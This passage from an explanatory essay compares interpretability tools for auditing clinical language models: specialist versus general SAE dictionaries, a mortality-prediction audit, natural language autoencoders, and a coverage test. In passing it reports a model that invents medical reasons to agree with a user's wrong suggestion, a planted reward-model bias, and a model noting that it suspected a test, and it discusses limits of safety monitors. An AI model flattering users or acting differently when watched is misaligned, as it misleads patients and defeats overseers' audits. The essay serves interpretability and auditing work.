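A medical dictionary could have changed the finding that medical features are inactive just before the answer. For Gemma 3 12B, the researchers also translated the activations at that token into written descriptions. All 60 were mainly about the multiple-choice format but also mentioned medical content. The emergency classifier also worked fairly well at that token. So the model had kept some clinical information that the three chosen features didn't capture. A dictionary with more features for urgency or specific symptoms might have captured it, but so might other features in the general dictionary,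 since the researchers used only three of its 16,384 features per layer.

### The mortality audit

*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* used the specialist dictionaries trained on 200,000 MIMIC notes to audit two small clinical encoders. The encoders predict from an intensive-care patient's discharge note whether the patient will die within 30 days. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite labelled each feature three times, based on the ten examples that activated it most strongly. If all three labels described a feature as a formatting or de-identification artifact, and none as related to mortality, the researchers subtracted it from the model's activations during fine-tuning. The suppressed features include those for line breaks, list separators and the bracketed placeholders that replace patients' names and dates.

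This raised the AUC from 0.832 to 0.858 in the most successful configuration. The AUC rose in five of the eight main comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and fell in three. Blocking the same number of mortality-related features made predictions worse, which suggests the choice of features mattered.

A general dictionary would very likely have features for line breaks and lists, because web pages are full of them. The placeholders are a better argument for training on specialist text, because they rarely appear outside de-identified records. But anyone who reads a few notes will notice them. The researchers also tried deleting the visible artifacts from the notes before training. In the best configuration, this gave an AUC of 0.855, almost the same as suppressing the features, but it did less well in the other settings. The bracketed placeholders probably contributed little to the gains,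 because they come from the older MIMIC-III notes, whereas the researchers fine-tuned on MIMIC-IV, which marks deleted details with underscores.

The specialist dictionaries didn't prevent misleading labels. A short table labels one feature that raises the predicted risk of death "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease. A longer one describes the same feature as worsening or new symptoms, and its example mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like standard advice on when to call the surgeon. In the longer table, the feature that raises the risk most fires on descriptions of a soft abdomen with normal bowel sounds, a reassuring finding. That feature is missing from the short table, whose contents the paper describes as clinically plausible. It could reflect the style of certain notes, the sort of artifact the audit was meant to remove.

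Gemini also classified more than three quarters of the ClinicalBERT features as related to mortality, so its threshold for doing so was apparently low. The paper acknowledges that clinicians should check the labels.

### Would medical text supply the missing features?

One audit found a fault involving lettered options and the other found one involving formatting. Neither fault involved a rare diagnosis or drug interaction. Earlier examples are similar. The feature that made models trained on bad medical advice harmful was mostly about reckless investments and role-play, and a general dictionary was enough to find a feature for patients' race. A dictionary trained only on medical text would have less room for features like these.

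An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose half of the possible faults involve medical concepts. The general dictionary covers 40% of the medical faults and 80% of the others, while the medical dictionary covers 90% of the medical faults and 30% of the others. The last column rests on the assumption that, for each kind of fault, using both dictionaries covers only what the better one covers alone.

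| | General | Medical | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical faults covered | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| Other faults covered | 80% | 30% | 80% |
| All faults covered | 60% | 60% | 85% |
| Chance of a fault after finding nothing | 4.9% | 4.9% | 2.5% |

Adding the medical dictionary to the general one halves the remaining risk here, while replacing the general one has no benefit. This is a good argument for the residual recipe, which keeps the general features. A medical dictionary can therefore help as an addition if it covers more medical faults, but nobody has measured whether it does.

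Some faults may not correspond to a single feature in any dictionary. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) used SAEs to study how MedGemma-27B invents medical reasons to support a user's wrong suggestion. They found that this bias is highly distributed and takes several forms. Training a dictionary on more medical text won't necessarily produce one feature for a tendency spread over many.

Computing costs are not a strong reason to avoid a medical dictionary. Metzger and colleagues estimate that training one on tens of billions of tokens costs $1,000 to $4,000, though each layer needs its own dictionary and trying several settings can raise the total above $10,000. The medical dictionaries described so far used well under a billion tokens. Labelling is the bigger expense if doctors do it, and they may disagree. In one of Metzger and colleagues' examples, a feature fires on "chest pain", "ST segment"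 and "troponin", which one physician might label as a heart attack and another as unstable angina.

### Cheaper methods have domain gaps too

A labelled probe is the obvious choice for a known risk, but its labelled examples introduce a domain gap of their own. A probe for missed emergencies may learn to recognize who wrote the cases, as may have happened in Basu and colleagues' study, and a probe trained at a single hospital may learn that hospital's templates. Labelling a few hundred local notes would reveal the problem and might fix it. Neither probes nor difference-of-means directions can find a fault that nobody thought to label, because both are built from labelled examples.

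An auditor can study a model's neurons without labels or a trained dictionary. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They find that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture them and predict when they fire. If they are right, an auditor could start with neurons and wouldn't lose concepts to a dictionary that was too small to hold them. The gap between general and medical text would instead affect the descriptions. One neuron in the paper responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A neuron might likewise respond to something that is rare on web pages but common in ward notes, and a description written from web pages would leave it out.

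Another option is the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic's October 2026 update improves. A Jacobian records how much each output changes when each coordinate of an activation changes. The original lens averages Jacobians over many tokens to get one linear map per layer, which turns an activation into a list of words. The improved version groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and mostly discards groups that give poor results. It better reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, which an auditor would want to see for a drug interaction. But if the activations from clinical shorthand formed one of the discarded groups, the lens would also have a gap. The lens also reads out only single tokens, and many drug names take several.

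Methods that produce whole sentences avoid that restriction. A natural language autoencoder consists of two copies of the model under study. One copy, $V$, receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The other, $R$, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(z)\big\rVert^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

This loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both copies on summaries of the passages that the activations come from. They then use reinforcement learning to improve the reconstruction. After this training, the descriptions account for 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations.

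This method found the cause in the reward-model test where the general dictionary failed. The researchers trained it on generic text, without the invented Oxford documents, and its descriptions still referred to known reward-model biases and sometimes named the study. They attribute this to its starting weights. $V$ begins as a copy of the model under audit, so it already has whatever that model learned. This is an advantage when auditing a medical model, because a copy of MedGemma starts with what MedGemma learned about conditions such as serotonin syndrome, while an SAE has to learn each feature from its own training text.

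However, the descriptions often get details wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text are more reliable than claims about specifics. A description of a passage on Korean history might correctly identify the dynasty but name a source that the passage never mentions. The equivalent mistake with a clinical note would be to get the type of drug right, a blood thinner, but name heparin instead of warfarin. An auditor can check such a claim against the note, but not a claim about what the model has concluded. Claims that recur over several tokens are more likely to be true. Nobody seems to have compared the error rate on clinical notes with the rate on web text.

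Finding nothing with this method is also weak evidence that nothing is there. Each description can run to nearly 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 2,000-token note could produce close to a million tokens of text, and auditors therefore describe only a sample. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the researchers sampled 50 tokens from each response and missed some cases in which the model had openly written that it suspected a test. The choice of layer also affects what auditors find. In the reward-model test, descriptions from a later layer mentioned individual biases but not their common cause.

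One could instead train a model to answer questions about activations. *LatentQA* does this, and according to its abstract, the main difficulty is collecting activations paired with descriptions. That data is another source of a domain gap, because a model trained on descriptions of ordinary conversations may not answer questions about lab results well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained such models too, and found that rewording a question could raise or lower scores by about ten points.

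Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at decomposing models completely into interpretable parts, and now concentrates on work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Tools that turn activations into text already underlie some of its monitors, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defense. This judgment is about general models, not medical ones, but it still makes it hard to argue that a medical audit requires a medical dictionary. For an audit today, it seems sensible to use text descriptions of activations to suggest possible faults, then test each one with a probe or a changed prompt.

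### Measuring coverage before choosing a dictionary

Before using a dictionary, a hospital or developer can measure its coverage. The test starts with a list of concepts drawn at random from an ontology, with equal numbers of common, uncommon and rare ones. The list should also include things that disease ontologies don't contain, such as the patient's race, the answer format and text copied from an earlier note.

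For each concept, clinicians label notes that do and don't contain it. The two sets of notes should be similar, so notes about ketoacidosis should be compared with notes about patients who have diabetes without ketoacidosis. Auditors should also delete headings that state the diagnosis. They then use one group of patients to pick the best feature from each dictionary and fit a probe, and score the features and the probe on different patients, preferably at another hospital. The probe and the features should have access to the same tokens.

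The probe shows whether the information is there to find. If it does no better than guessing, the model may not represent the concept at that layer, and the dictionary shouldn't lose marks for it. For the rest, one can count a concept as covered when the best feature comes within, say, 0.05 of the probe's AUC. These are invented results for six concepts:

| Concept | Probe AUC | Best general feature | Best medical feature |
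|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Serotonin syndrome | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Warfarin with ibuprofen, against either drug alone | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Patient's race | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| A very rare enzyme disorder | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

With the enzyme disorder excluded, five concepts remain. The general dictionary covers two of them, the medical dictionary covers three, and the two together cover four. By the earlier calculation, the chance that the fault is present after an audit finds nothing would be 6.6% with the general dictionary, 4.9% with the medical one and 3.0% with both. Neither dictionary covers the drug interaction, so checking for it requires a probe.

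A real test needs far more concepts. With 100 concepts, a measured coverage of 60% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the test could distinguish 60% from 90% but not from 65%. Rare diagnoses are harder to score because few notes contain them. With only 20 positive notes, the standard error of an AUC near 0.9 is almost 0.05, about as large as the cut-off. Scoring both dictionaries on the same notes removes some of this noise, and training each from several random starts also helps.

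A model may also divide medicine up differently from the ontology. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that the features of a model trained on hospital records form a set of clinical concepts distinct from the International Classification of Diseases. A dictionary could therefore score badly without missing any information. Repeating the test with groups of up to four features per concept would catch many of the cases in which a diagnosis is split across features rather than missing.

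The test uses labels to find the best feature, which an auditor looking for an unknown fault can't do. So it measures whether a feature exists, not whether anyone would notice it. To estimate how often reviewers would notice a fault, one could plant one in a model, give them only the feature labels and activations for a set of notes, and ask what is unusual about the model.

How to spend the money depends on how far each dictionary falls short of the probe. If the general dictionary performs nearly as well as the probe on most concepts, relabelling its features from clinical notes is probably a better investment than training new ones. If the general dictionary falls short but the medical one doesn't, the medical one is worth adding. If both fall well short, the money should go into labelled notes and probes.
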